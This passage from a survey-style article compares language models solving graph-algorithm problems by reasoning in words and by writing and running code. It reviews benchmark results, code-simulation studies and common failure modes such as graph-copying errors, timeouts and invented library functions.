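The inline results seem to conflict with those from GrAlgoBench, where the graph was also in the prompt. With code, Qwen3-32B's majority-vote accuracy was 93% to 96% on GrAlgoBench graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, but its inline score on 100-node GraphGym graphs was 42%.

GraphGym's tasks are more varied, and many combine several problems. Its graphs are also denser, averaging 881 edges at 100 nodes. An unweighted edge takes about six tokens, so copying an average graph into a program would take about 5,300. GraphGym limited most answers, including any reasoning, to 8,192 tokens, while GrAlgoBench allowed 32,768. Qwen3-32B gave no valid output for 114 of the 404 inline questions at this size, and only 18 of those were missing from the benchmark. It scored 80% on the same tasks when the graph was in a file. Inline code can therefore work well on graphs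 of about 100 nodes if the model has room to copy the edges.

### Code compared with graph neural networks

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that passes information between neighbouring nodes of a graph. Wang and colleagues trained four kinds on 70 GraphGym tasks whose answer is a single value, using a separate network for each task. The networks averaged 45.5% exact match, while language models averaged 61.1% when writing code and 39.3% when answering in text.

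The networks were small, with only two rounds of message passing, so information about a node could travel just two edges. This is a serious handicap on tasks that involve long paths, and a deeper network might do better. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the approaches, because each network needed training data for its own task and the language models needed none.

### Wrong answers of different kinds

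Code helped much less in an earlier test. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 10,000 problems, half with small graphs and half with larger ones of up to 50 nodes. Four of the ten tasks have polynomial-time algorithms, and the other six are NP-hard.

Models had to give the path or set of nodes, not just a number. This let Tang and colleagues separate suboptimal answers, which obey the rules but aren't the best, from infeasible ones, which break the rules and which they call "hallucinatory". On the 12-edge graph from the first section, the round trip costing 26 is usable but suboptimal, because another costs 24. A trip that goes straight from node 8 to node 5 is infeasible because no edge joins them.

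Checking the nodes also catches answers that get the size right by luck. The largest clique in that graph has four nodes. A model that names nodes 0, 3, 4 and 8 has the right size, but nodes 4 and 8 share no edge, so the set is not a clique. That answer would count as correct on GrAlgoBench, which requires only the size.

The next table compares GPT-4o's results on GraphArena's problems when it answered directly and when it used code. The last two columns of the published results don't show how many answers are missing, but subtraction gives this figure.

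| Problems | Method | Correct | Suboptimal | Infeasible | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time, small | Direct | 76.9% | 7.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| | Code | 62.7% | 9.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| Polynomial-time, large | Direct | 43.5% | 15.4% | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| | Code | 51.1% | 10.9% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| NP-hard, small | Direct | 47.3% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 2.8% |
| | Code | 46.5% | 30.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
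| NP-hard, large | Direct | 6.3% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 3.0% |
| | Code | 7.9% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 17.8% |

On small polynomial-time problems, code lowered accuracy by 14 points. Tang and colleagues think GPT-4o made mistakes in extracting the graph from the text and in writing the programs. Direct reasoning was much weaker on large polynomial-time problems, so code was almost eight points more accurate there.

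Tang and colleagues emphasise that code reduced infeasible answers, particularly on large graphs. But missing answers rose at the same time. On large NP-hard problems, infeasible answers fell by 8 percentage points while missing ones rose by 15. A missing answer is less harmful than an invalid one that looks plausible, but the share of usable answers on these problems, whether correct or suboptimal, dropped from 53.4% to 46.8%.

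The paper's most striking result is a fall in infeasible answers from 61.1% to 31.4%. The first figure is for DeepSeek-V2 and the second appears to be for DeepSeek-Coder, a separate model specialised in programming, so the fall combines the effect of running code with the effect of changing models.

These results reflect how the models wrote code more than what code can do. Simple-RTC, from the previous section, later reached 97.5% on GraphArena with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o.

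### Did both methods get the same effort?

The same token limit constrains direct reasoning more than writing code. A program for a textbook problem may take a few hundred tokens when the graph is in a file, but working through a 100-node graph in words can take many thousands. GraphGym's limit of 8,192 tokens probably held back the reasoning models in text mode. In GrAlgoBench, where the limit was four times as high, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55% on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, scored 30%. The order was reversed in GraphGym's text mode at 100 nodes, where R1 scored 35% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 54%. V3.2 is newer than V3, which may explain part of the reversal, but a tight token limit would produce the same pattern.

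Extra attempts don't make direct reasoning as accurate as running code, at least for older models. Qwen3-32B found no correct spanning tree in any of its attempts on GrAlgoBench's larger graphs. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 16 attempts at three GraphArena tasks and used a checker to select the best answer. Infeasible answers became much rarer, but accuracy improved mainly on the easiest task, finding the separate pieces of a graph.

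GraphGym's setup also put code at a disadvantage. Models wrote one program per question and couldn't correct it after an error message, whereas today's coding agents routinely do. None of the three studies gave the two methods equal budgets of computing time or money, so they can't show which is more accurate on the same budget.

They also don't show how much accuracy code adds for the strongest current models. GrAlgoBench and GraphArena tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the only OpenAI model in GraphGym is o4-mini, from April 2025. Direct reasoning has improved since then, as the GraphWalks scores show. If a newer model can reason through a 100-node graph with almost no errors, code may add as little there as it did for Gemma on 10 nodes.

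Better reasoning doesn't make larger graphs fit in a prompt, but a program can read them from a file. Wang and colleagues estimate that a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes shares an edge, fills a million-token context window at about 600 nodes. A graph of 10,000 nodes with only 5% of the possible edges would take 19.5 million tokens to write out.

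## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

When a model switches from direct reasoning to code delegation, it writes a program instead of sentences, and an interpreter carries out the steps instead of the model. The tests in the previous section changed both at once, so they can't show which change raised accuracy.

Writing code might help even if nobody runs it. To write a program, a model has to name the variables, fix the order of the steps and state exactly when to stop, and doing so may improve its reasoning. If so, models without an interpreter could get part of the benefit. Researchers can test this with in-model simulation, in which the model predicts its own program's output.

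### The three-route experiment

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had models answer each problem twice. In one reply the model reasoned in words and could not use code. In the other it wrote a Python program, traced its execution in words and gave an answer. The researchers then ran the same program in Python, so any difference between the simulated and executed answers comes from whether the model or the Python interpreter carried out the program.

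The 40 tasks include arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, graph algorithms and NP-hard optimisation, and every problem has one checkable answer. Six models each answered 1,113 problems under three random seeds, which makes 20,034 three-way comparisons. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral. Most are small, and all were old by late 2026.

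| What the model wrote | What carried out the steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The model | 17.21% |
| A program | The model | 17.37% |
| The same program | Python | 48.84% |

Writing code added 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), while running it added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). The first interval rules out any sizeable average benefit from the code format on these tasks.

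The pattern held for all six models. The largest effects of writing code were a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and a gain of 0.8 for Codestral, the only model that specialises in programming. Running the code added 24 to 37 points.

### Splitting the gap in two

Tong and colleagues divide the gap between simulating and running into two parts. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it, and ¬C the event that it doesn't, whether it crashes or prints something wrong. Two more quantities describe the model's simulation:

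- e_C is the chance that the model's answer is wrong although the program is right.
- r is the chance that the model's answer is right although the program is not.

Running the program fails only when the program itself does, so its error rate is Pr(¬C). Simulation fails if the model misreads a good program, or if the program is bad and the model doesn't make up for it. Its error rate is

Pr(C)·e_C + Pr(¬C)·(1 − r)

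Subtracting the first error rate from the second leaves

gap = Pr(C)·e_C − Pr(¬C)·r

The shortest-path program from the first section illustrates both terms. If the program is correct and prints 4, but the model misses an update and predicts 6, the case counts towards the first term. If the program leaves out the weights and prints 2, but the model answers 4 because the question gives the weights, the case counts towards the second.

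The first term measured 33.08 points and the second 1.61, which accounts for the 31.47-point gap. Running the programs in Python gave the right answer for 48.84% of them, so e_C was about 68% and r about 3%. This value of e_C means that the models got the output of a correct program wrong about two times out of three.

The second term may overstate how often models repaired a bad program, because a model can ignore its own program and answer from the question. That possibility also weakens the comparison between words and simulated code. If the models wrote a program but then solved the problem as they would have without it, the equal scores are weak evidence about whether careful simulation would help.

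Under this formula, the benefit of running code shrinks as e_C falls. A model that simulated every program perfectly would gain only speed and lower cost from an interpreter.

### Does code leave anything out?

Tong and colleagues also tested whether reasoning in words contains something useful that a program lacks. They gave three of the models problems in three versions: the question alone, the question with reasoning the model had written in words, and the question with a program the model had written and then translated into prose. Both additions raised accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant over 1,000 problems per model.

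The detailed figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 are less clear-cut. It scored 39.0% on the question alone, 52.0% with translated code and 56.5% with its original reasoning. The translation prompt for that comparison included ten worked examples. In a smaller test, translated code trailed the original reasoning by 13.3 points with no examples, by 5.7 with five, and at every setting in between. If the ten-example comparison used all 1,000 problems, chance would produce a gap as large as 4.5 points only about one time in 20.

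More examples generally narrowed the shortfall, so some of it probably came from the translation rather than from a lack of information in the programs. A model's original reasoning also tends to include worked-out numbers, whereas a description of a program gives only the method.

A proof accompanies the experiment, for a much simpler situation. It treats each explanation as a list of numbers in two groups. The core determines the answer and might include the rule for updating a table of distances. The surface covers wording, variable names and layout. The proof makes these assumptions:

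- Code and prose share the same core.
- Prose has all the surface variation of code plus some more, which averages out to zero and carries no information about the answer.
- The answer is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus random error.
- The reader predicts the answer with its own weighted sum of all the numbers.

The reader's expected squared error is higher on prose than on code by the average of (v·η)², where η is the extra variation in prose and v is the weight the reader gives to surface details. This average can't be negative, so no reader of this kind does worse on code.

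This follows almost directly from assuming that prose is code plus irrelevant noise, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. The proof also shows only that code is no worse than prose, so the claim that code is no better depends on the experiment.

### Do graph tasks follow the same pattern?

The study gives no separate scores for graph problems. The closest substitute is a breakdown of scores by how the standard algorithm's running time grows with the input size, n.

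| Running time and tasks | Problems | Words | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Logarithmic: binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Proportional to n: selection, string matching | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Proportional to n²: includes graph and shortest-path tasks | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard: includes travelling salesman and edge-disjoint paths | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
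| Ten other tasks | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the two rows with most of the graph tasks match the overall result. Simulating code did about as well as reasoning in words, and running the code added 28 points in one row and 53 in the other. The NP-hard row accounts for more than half of the total gain from running code, but it doesn't measure only graph problems. It also includes integer linear programming, which means finding the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints. One of its graph tasks is a shortest-path problem, the usual version of which has a polynomial-time algorithm.

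If both methods score near zero, their scores can't differ much, so a benefit from writing code could be missed. The arithmetic tasks are the best check on this because models got nearly half of them right by reasoning in words, which left plenty of room for change in either direction. Writing code raised that score by only one point.

The zeros in the last row probably come from the required answer format or the grading. All six models failed these ten tasks even with Python, but the tasks include sorting, along with scheduling and the study's only minimum-spanning-tree problem, and models that can write a working travelling-salesman program can certainly sort a list. The ten tasks lower all three averages without changing their order.

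About 70% of the programs that failed in Python ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Another 12% crashed while running, 9% had syntax errors and 9% exceeded the time limit. Each model wrote its program in a single call and never saw an error message. A repair loop could have used the messages from the crashes and syntax errors, which made up about a fifth of the failures, so the experiment may understate what running code can add.

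### Stronger models

Tong and colleagues ran smaller tests of 350 problems each on two frontier models from early 2026 and two coding models. The published percentages exclude some answers, and the number excluded varies greatly.

| Model | Words | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |
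| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 56.0% (159 of 284) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2% (104 of 344) | 26.9% (94 of 350) | 56.2% (168 of 299) |

The row for Claude Opus 4.6 can't support a conclusion either way, because more than half of the simulated answers and more than half of the executed ones are missing. It seems to show a gain of 21 points from writing code without running it, but Opus gave the largest number of correct answers when it reasoned in words, so counting missing answers as wrong would reverse the order.

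The GPT-5.4 results are more informative because few answers are missing. Writing code made almost no difference, and running it added about 13 points, or 9 if missing answers count as wrong. This gain is well below the 31 points for the older models, as expected if GPT-5.4 simulates programs more accurately. For Grok, the gain depends entirely on how missing answers are counted.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) directly measured how well models simulate a program's execution. Models received a program and its input and had to predict the exact output without tools. The 400 cases came mostly from programming contests, and each had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one case, the main loop ran five times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second.

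At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones. At minimal effort, it correctly predicted 46.2% and 32.9%. Its error rates at high effort, 7% and 23%, are far below the 68% for the six older models, although the two studies used different programs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 65.5% when it had to give the values of certain variables partway through the longer run. The model may sometimes have reached the final output by recognising the algorithm or finding a formula, without following each step. These questions also required several values in a set format, which could explain some of the drop.

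Results were much worse on the graph code in the study, NetworkX's network simplex routine, which finds the cheapest way to send a required flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted six of 60 final outputs and none of 60 intermediate states. The other six combinations of model and reasoning setting got nothing right. The grading for this routine was strict, but ignoring stray spaces would have added only five correct answers across all seven combinations. One routine can't represent all graph code, but it shows that strong results on contest programs don't carry over to every library function.

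La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues had already found in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) that models simulate a routine less well as its computational complexity increases. They proposed prompting models to go through the code line by line.

Training can also improve a model's ability to simulate running code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment by Meta in which training on records of Python runs raised a model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on a software-engineering benchmark stayed at about 18%. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models learned to predict the output of their own programs and used these predictions to choose among candidate solutions without running them. This improved correctness by up to 5.5%.

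### Pseudocode prompts for graph problems

Some studies report that code-like text helps even when it isn't run. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) describes a method that turns a question into code, keeps the original sentences as comments and gives the result back to the model. With these prompts, models reasoned better about questions whose answers depend on which conditions hold, and kept better track of variables.

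The main evidence for graphs comes from *Graph Reasoning with Large Language Models via Pseudo-code Prompting*, in which Skianis, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis wrote pseudo-code prompts for ten tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, without an interpreter, on graphs of 5 to 51 nodes. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with asking the plain question, averaged over three graph sizes.

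| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Count the edges | +12 | +18 |
| Count the separate pieces | +1 | +19 |
| Shortest path | +14 | −2 |
| Split into two groups with no edges inside either | +8 | 0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | +1 | 0 |
| Order by prerequisites | −11 | +3 |
| Count a node's edges | −8 | +3 |
| List a node's neighbours | −6 | 0 |
| Count the nodes | −20 | +2 |
| Detect a cycle | +37 | −55 |

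The average gain from pseudocode over all tasks and both models is 0.8 points. Skianis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pseudocode generally helps. Their strongest evidence is from edge counting, where Mixtral counted the edges of medium-sized graphs correctly 89% of the time with pseudocode and one solved example, compared with 9% with the example alone.

The opposite results for cycles probably reflect a tendency to favor yes or no regardless of the graph. About nine in ten of the medium-sized random graphs should contain a cycle, so a model that always said yes would score about 90%. Without pseudocode, Mixtral scored 93% on these graphs and GPT-3.5 scored 7%. With pseudocode, Mixtral scored 36% and GPT-3.5 scored 47%. Leaving out this task raises the average gain to 1.9 points.

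People wrote the pseudocode in these prompts, so the models received a correct algorithm as well as a code-like format. In the three-route experiment, the models had to devise the algorithm themselves.

### Simulating only the lines that cannot run

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined simulation with an interpreter. The method suits questions such as how many items on a list are fruits. The model writes a program that loops over the list and calls a function named *is_fruit*, which doesn't exist. Python runs the program line by line. When a line fails, the model predicts how that line would have changed the variables, and Python continues from there.

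Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models of the time found difficult. With text-davinci-003, it scored 84%, compared with 72% for reasoning in words. They also tried having the model simulate the whole program, and having Python run it with no help from the model. Together with the three-route experiment, this gives four comparisons of the same three methods:

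| Study and tasks | Words | Code, simulated | Code, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, 40 algorithmic tasks | 17% | 17% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues, 11 algorithmic tasks, text-davinci-003 | 71% | 58% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues, GSM8K word problems, text-davinci-003 | 63% | 45% | 71% |
| Li and colleagues, all 23 tasks, GPT-4 | 78% | 75% | 82% |

Running the code had the highest average in every comparison, and having the model simulate it never clearly beat reasoning in words. The simulated scores for text-davinci-003 come from prompts that made the model write out the variables after each step. Without this step, its scores fell to 50% on the algorithmic tasks and 22% on the word problems, so the scores depend on how the model simulates the code.

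The averages combine very different results across tasks. Simulated code was more accurate than reasoning in words on four of the 11 algorithmic tasks. On one task, working out when a person was free, accuracy rose from 60% in words to 99% when the model wrote code and predicted the result directly. On multi-step arithmetic, accuracy was 48% in words, 0% with simulated code and 100% when Python ran the program.

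The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Code-like text can help a model organise a problem, and pseudocode can supply a method the model lacks, but both can also make its answers worse. In the pseudocode study, the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The same may have happened in the three-route experiment, which doesn't report results for each task. Neither result rules out a benefit on a particular task.

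The full *Chain of Code* method scored 95% on the algorithmic tasks, 15 points more than Python alone. The extra points came largely from programs with lines that Python couldn't run. A program for a classical graph task normally has no such lines, so a model with access to an interpreter has little reason to simulate any of it.

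## When does writing code fail?

An interpreter always gives the same output when it runs the same program on the same input with the same settings, including the random seed if the program uses random numbers. That output can still be wrong, because a mistake in the code recurs every time a graph triggers it.

Benchmark answer keys, which usually come from programs, contain such mistakes. Besides the ones in GraphWiz, Hu and colleagues found an error in GraphInstruct's questions on PageRank, which scores each node based on the scores of the nodes that link to it. One question asks which node in a five-node directed graph scores highest after three rounds of the calculation. The key gives node 1, but working through the three rounds by hand puts node 2 first and node 1 third.

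Models often write faulty programs too. About a fifth of GraphGym's reference programs were wrong at first, even though the same model had defined the tasks. Wang and colleagues lost 132 of their 400 candidate tasks when they ran the graph generators and reference programs.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the model, which may write a different program the next time someone asks, because models usually choose each word partly at random. GraphGym turned this randomness off and took one answer per question, so its scores can't show how much programs vary between attempts. Saving a working program and rerunning it gives more repeatable results than asking the model again.

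The main remedy for a wrong program is to test it on graphs small enough to solve by hand and let the model correct it, as GraphSkill does. On graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 nodes, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B reached about 85% accuracy with one round of correction and 99% with up to five. The larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, got almost all of their improvement from the first round.

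Error messages alone did not help those two larger models, as an earlier section described. This may be partly because GraphSkill instructs the model to write programs that catch every error and return *None*, Python's empty value. A program that would have crashed then finishes normally, so the repair loop gets no error message. Error messages may be more useful in a system that lets programs crash.

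### Getting the graph into the program

When the graph is in the prompt, the program has to contain it or read it from the text. GraphGym's lenient inline scores don't measure this step, because the grading software runs only the function that solves the task, on a correct copy of the graph.

The next table compares these scores with Wang and colleagues' stricter grading of whole programs, which also requires the program's graph to match the original exactly. The table shows exact match averaged over all four graph sizes, and its last column shows the share of graphs that the model's program reproduced exactly.

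| Model | Code, graph in a file | Inline, solving function only | Inline, whole program | Text | Graphs reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74.0% | 57.3% | 32.0% | 48.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.8% | 46.7% | 38.5% | 44.5% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.3% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 47.4% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.5% | 34.9% | 29.9% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| Average of 15 models | 63.1% | 39.0% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 54.5% |

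For o4-mini, inline code scores 8 points higher than text when only the solving function is graded, but 17 points lower when the whole program is graded. Under this stricter grading, text scores higher for 10 of the 15 models. Inline code scores higher for Qwen2.5-72B and the four Llama models, though by less than a point for two of the Llama models. For Gemma, text scores higher even when only the solving function is graded, by 47.4% to 36.0%.

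These figures are less exact than they look. Gemma's score for whole programs is higher than its score for the solving function alone, which is impossible if both cover the same questions. The 54.5% also excludes at least some prompts that were too long to process. DeepSeek-V3.2 could not have reproduced 88.4% of all graphs, because its service rejected about a fifth of its inline prompts for length.

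Some models, DeepSeek-R1 in particular, sometimes wrote the solving function but left out the graph, so a low figure in the last column doesn't always mean that a model copied badly. Leaving out the graph helps under the lenient grading, because copying a long edge list can use up the space for the answer. In the test that sized graphs to each model's context window, R1 still scored 50% with inline code when the prompt nearly filled the window. Gemma, which tried to write out every edge, scored 0% with inline code when the prompt took up only a quarter of its window, compared with 37.5% in text and 75% with the graph in a file.

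Copying a graph is hard mainly because every edge has to be right. An average 100-node GraphGym graph has 881 edges. If errors are independent, a model has to copy each edge with about 99.92% accuracy to get the whole graph right even half the time.

Loading the graph from a file removes the problem, and it improved the scores of all 15 models. The gains over the lenient inline scores ranged from 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B to more than 38 for Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models gain less because they also struggle with the algorithm. In the context-window test, file-loaded code averaged 73.2% on graphs of 10 nodes and 64.6% on graphs that would have nearly filled the window. Over the same range, inline code fell from 75.6% to 11.8%.

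If a user pastes the graph into the prompt, ordinary software can save the text to a file, and the model can write a program to read it. Simple-RTC extracts graphs this way, and its results on GraphQA and GraphInstruct are near-perfect, so extraction must have succeeded almost every time. But the graphs in those benchmarks are small and regular in format, and the model still has to read the whole question once before it writes the extraction program. A graph larger than the context window therefore has to be in a file before the model starts.

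### Running out of time or memory

A program that reads a graph from a file can still run out of time or memory while processing it. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's programs exceeded GraphGym's 60-second limit on 42.8% of the 10,000-node questions, or about 173 of 404. But if this count includes the 168 questions missing at this size, only about five programs ran out of time.

The context window was a much tighter limit. At 10,000 nodes, DeepSeek-V3.2's service rejected the inline prompts for at least about 60% of the real questions because they were too long. This estimate subtracts every missing question from the number of rejected prompts.

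A poor choice of algorithm can make an easy problem too slow. For example, the Floyd–Warshall method can find a graph's diameter, but it runs three nested loops over all the nodes. For 10,000 nodes, that means a trillion steps, or about 28 hours at ten million steps a second. If the edges have no weights, a program can instead run a breadth-first search from each node. GraphGym's graphs of this size average about 14,900 edges, so the searches would take roughly 400 million steps, or 40 seconds at the same speed. Both programs are correct, so a test on a three-node graph would not reveal that the first is too slow.

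The context-window test may contain cases like this. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 received the same tasks and graphs, with the graphs in files. On the largest graphs, R1 scored 75% and V3.2 scored 54%, a difference of only five answers out of 24 questions per model. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the failures in this mode to timeouts.

For NP-hard problems, exact methods become impractical at much smaller sizes. For example, Simple-RTC's table-based program for the travelling salesman problem makes about (n − 1)(n − 2) · 2ⁿ⁻³ comparisons to fill its table for n cities if every pair is linked. The estimates in the next table assume that the program makes ten million comparisons a second and uses eight bytes per cell.

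| Cities | Comparisons | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 million | 4.5 seconds | 0.17 gigabytes |
| 30 | 109 billion | 3 hours | 258 gigabytes |
| 40 | 204 trillion | 8 months | 352,000 gigabytes |

With 30 cities, ten more than in GraphArena's largest tours, the program would run out of memory on an ordinary computer before it ran out of time. On the larger graphs in GraphArena's other NP-hard tasks, Simple-RTC scored between 96.6% and 100% on three tasks, but 68.6% on finding the largest structure that two graphs share.

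Setting a time limit and asking for a faster program, as GRRAF does, helps when a faster exact method exists. Otherwise, an approximate answer is often good enough for the user. NetworkX includes approximate methods for the travelling salesman problem that can handle far more than 40 cities. Most of the benchmarks discussed here would mark a tour wrong if it were even slightly longer than the best one, so their scores understate how useful code can be on large NP-hard problems.

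### Problems without a ready-made function

Many of GraphGym's LeetCode tasks need more than a library call. *Cheapest Flights Within K Stops*, for example, adds a limit on stops to the shortest-path problem.

Suppose a traveller on the 12-edge graph from the first section wants the cheapest route from node 3 to node 5 with at most one stop. The right answer is 7, through node 4, but the standard shortest-path function returns 5, for a route with two stops. A model might try to fix this by adding a stop counter to Dijkstra's algorithm while still keeping only the cheapest route to each node. That program would find no route. The cheapest way to reach node 4 goes through node 0 and uses up the one stop, so the program discards the direct edge it needs. The same thing happens at node 6. A correct program has to record the cheapest route to each node separately for each number of stops.

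On tasks built from a single problem, code averaged 63.4% on the textbook problems and 47.4% on the LeetCode ones. Some of this gap remains on very small graphs. On graphs with 10 nodes, DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini both scored 97.8% with code on the textbook problems, but 85% and 80% on the LeetCode ones.

Direct reasoning also did worse on unfamiliar problems, so they are not a reason to avoid code. Direct reasoning fell from 39.2% to 22.0%, about as many points as code, and lost a larger share of its score. Code was still more than twice as accurate on the LeetCode tasks, although these averages include the lenient inline scores.

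GraphAlgorithm, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, is a harder test. It has 239 competition problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis, with 3,041 test cases. In one problem, a tree is "good" if each node can be assigned a segment of a line so that two segments touch exactly when their nodes share an edge. The task is to find the largest good part of a given tree. No standard library function does this. The solver has to realise that the good trees are "caterpillars", which consist of a path and nodes attached directly to it. The solver then needs to find the path with the most nodes on it or next to it, which takes a small change to a textbook method.

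GPT-4o-mini scored 14.3% on GraphAlgorithm by reasoning in words. GraphTeam scored 8.7% with the same model, and GCoder scored 3.0%. Running code therefore didn't help these systems, which relied on library functions and past solutions. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, because a direct answer can be right by chance, while a program that crashes gives no answer.

Simple-RTC, again with GPT-4o-mini, reached 33.7%. Its accuracy rose significantly when Hu and colleagues gave the design step to a stronger reasoning model, either o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini still wrote the extraction program and the final code, so its main weakness on these problems was finding the algorithm. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably score much higher.

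Combining familiar problems also causes failures. One GraphGym pattern restricts a problem to part of the graph, such as finding the shortest path through nodes with at least a certain number of edges. Another changes the graph first, for example by removing its bridges, so a program that keeps using the original graph will give a wrong answer. When the graph was in a file, average accuracy fell from 70.0% on tasks built from one problem to 48.1% on tasks built from four. Copying errors can't explain this drop, because the models didn't have to copy the graph.

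GraphSkill's results suggest that documentation search and tests can prevent many of these failures. On ComplexGraph's composite tasks, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.7% when it wrote a single program without help and 96.7% when it used GraphSkill's search and tests. Those tasks combine only two or three algorithms, so GraphSkill may help less on GraphGym's longest combinations.

### Documentation that misleads

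Models sometimes call library functions that don't exist. GCoder did this often in GraphGym. In one set of runs with the graph in a file, 281 of its roughly 424 crashes came from missing or misused functions, such as *nx.local_clustering* and *nx.tree_radius*. It also wrote long edge lists into its programs even when the prompt gave a file path, and ran out of space. Some of these faults may come from the copy of GCoder that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, because its developers had not released the trained model.

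Looking up documentation can steer a model towards the wrong algorithm, even though it seems an obvious remedy for invented functions. Wang and colleagues gave three models the closest matches from GraphTeam's collection of NetworkX documentation. The table shows accuracy with code before and after adding this documentation, for tasks built from a single problem. The "story" versions describe an everyday situation without graph terms.

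| Type of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, graph terms | 75.3% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 71.3% | 39.4% → 45.0% |
| Textbook, story | 72.4% → 70.2% | 59.0% → 56.4% | 32.9% → 27.9% |
| LeetCode, graph terms | 60.5% → 57.2% | 48.0% → 42.4% | 21.8% → 26.0% |
| LeetCode, story | 58.9% → 56.4% | 47.6% → 41.4% | 22.0% → 17.4% |

The documentation helped all three models only on textbook problems stated in graph terms, where the search is most likely to find the right page. On a LeetCode task, the closest match is often a standard algorithm that almost fits, and Wang and colleagues think models copied such algorithms without adapting them. The search is also harder when a problem is written as a story, because the story may share few words with the documentation.

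Retrieval improved direct reasoning overall. Wang and colleagues argue that direct reasoning copes better with irrelevant material because there is no program for a bad passage to break. Their experiment can't confirm this because the models received different material in each mode, which could explain the difference. For direct reasoning, they received solution procedures that the researchers had written by hand for standard algorithms, and for writing code, they received library documentation.

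GraphSkill also found that giving a model documentation retrieved by keyword search could raise or lower its accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 94.1% on ComplexGraph's smaller graphs but fell from 88% to 80% on another benchmark, GTools-WL. Most GTools-WL scores are multiples of five, so this drop may come from only one or two programs.

Testing the programs made up for the loss. With GraphSkill's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 90% on GTools-WL using the same keyword search, and 100% using GraphSkill's own search. On ComplexGraph, the full system scored 91.7%, averaged over three models. Replacing its search with the keyword search reduced this to 83.0%, and removing the documentation reduced it to 78.3%. On those tasks, even documentation found by keyword search was therefore better than none, as long as the model could test its programs.

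### Problems told as stories

People who need a graph algorithm often don't know its name. Someone may ask how to connect every village with the least cable, which is a minimum-spanning-tree problem. If the model mistakes it for a shortest-path problem, its program will run without errors but print the wrong length.

GraphGym states every task both in graph terms and as a story, with the same graph and the same answer. The stories lowered accuracy only a little, from 52.5% to 49.6% with code and from 29.7% to 28.1% with direct reasoning in text. Wang and colleagues conclude that code is about twice as sensitive to the wording, because one misreading can ruin a whole program. Code did lose nearly twice as many percentage points (2.9 compared with 1.6), but both methods lost about 5.5% of their original accuracy.

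A few models did worse. When the graph was in a file, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.5% on tasks in graph terms and 56.9% on the stories. With inline code, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 8.5 points lower on the stories.

Tests that the model writes may not catch its misreading of a problem. If it misreads the village question as asking for a shortest path, it will work out the expected answers on that basis, and the wrong program will pass. Simple-RTC restates the problem before designing an algorithm, which gives a person a chance to notice the mistake, but Hu and colleagues did not measure that step's effect separately. A worked example from the user is a stronger check because its answer doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

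## What does each approach cost?

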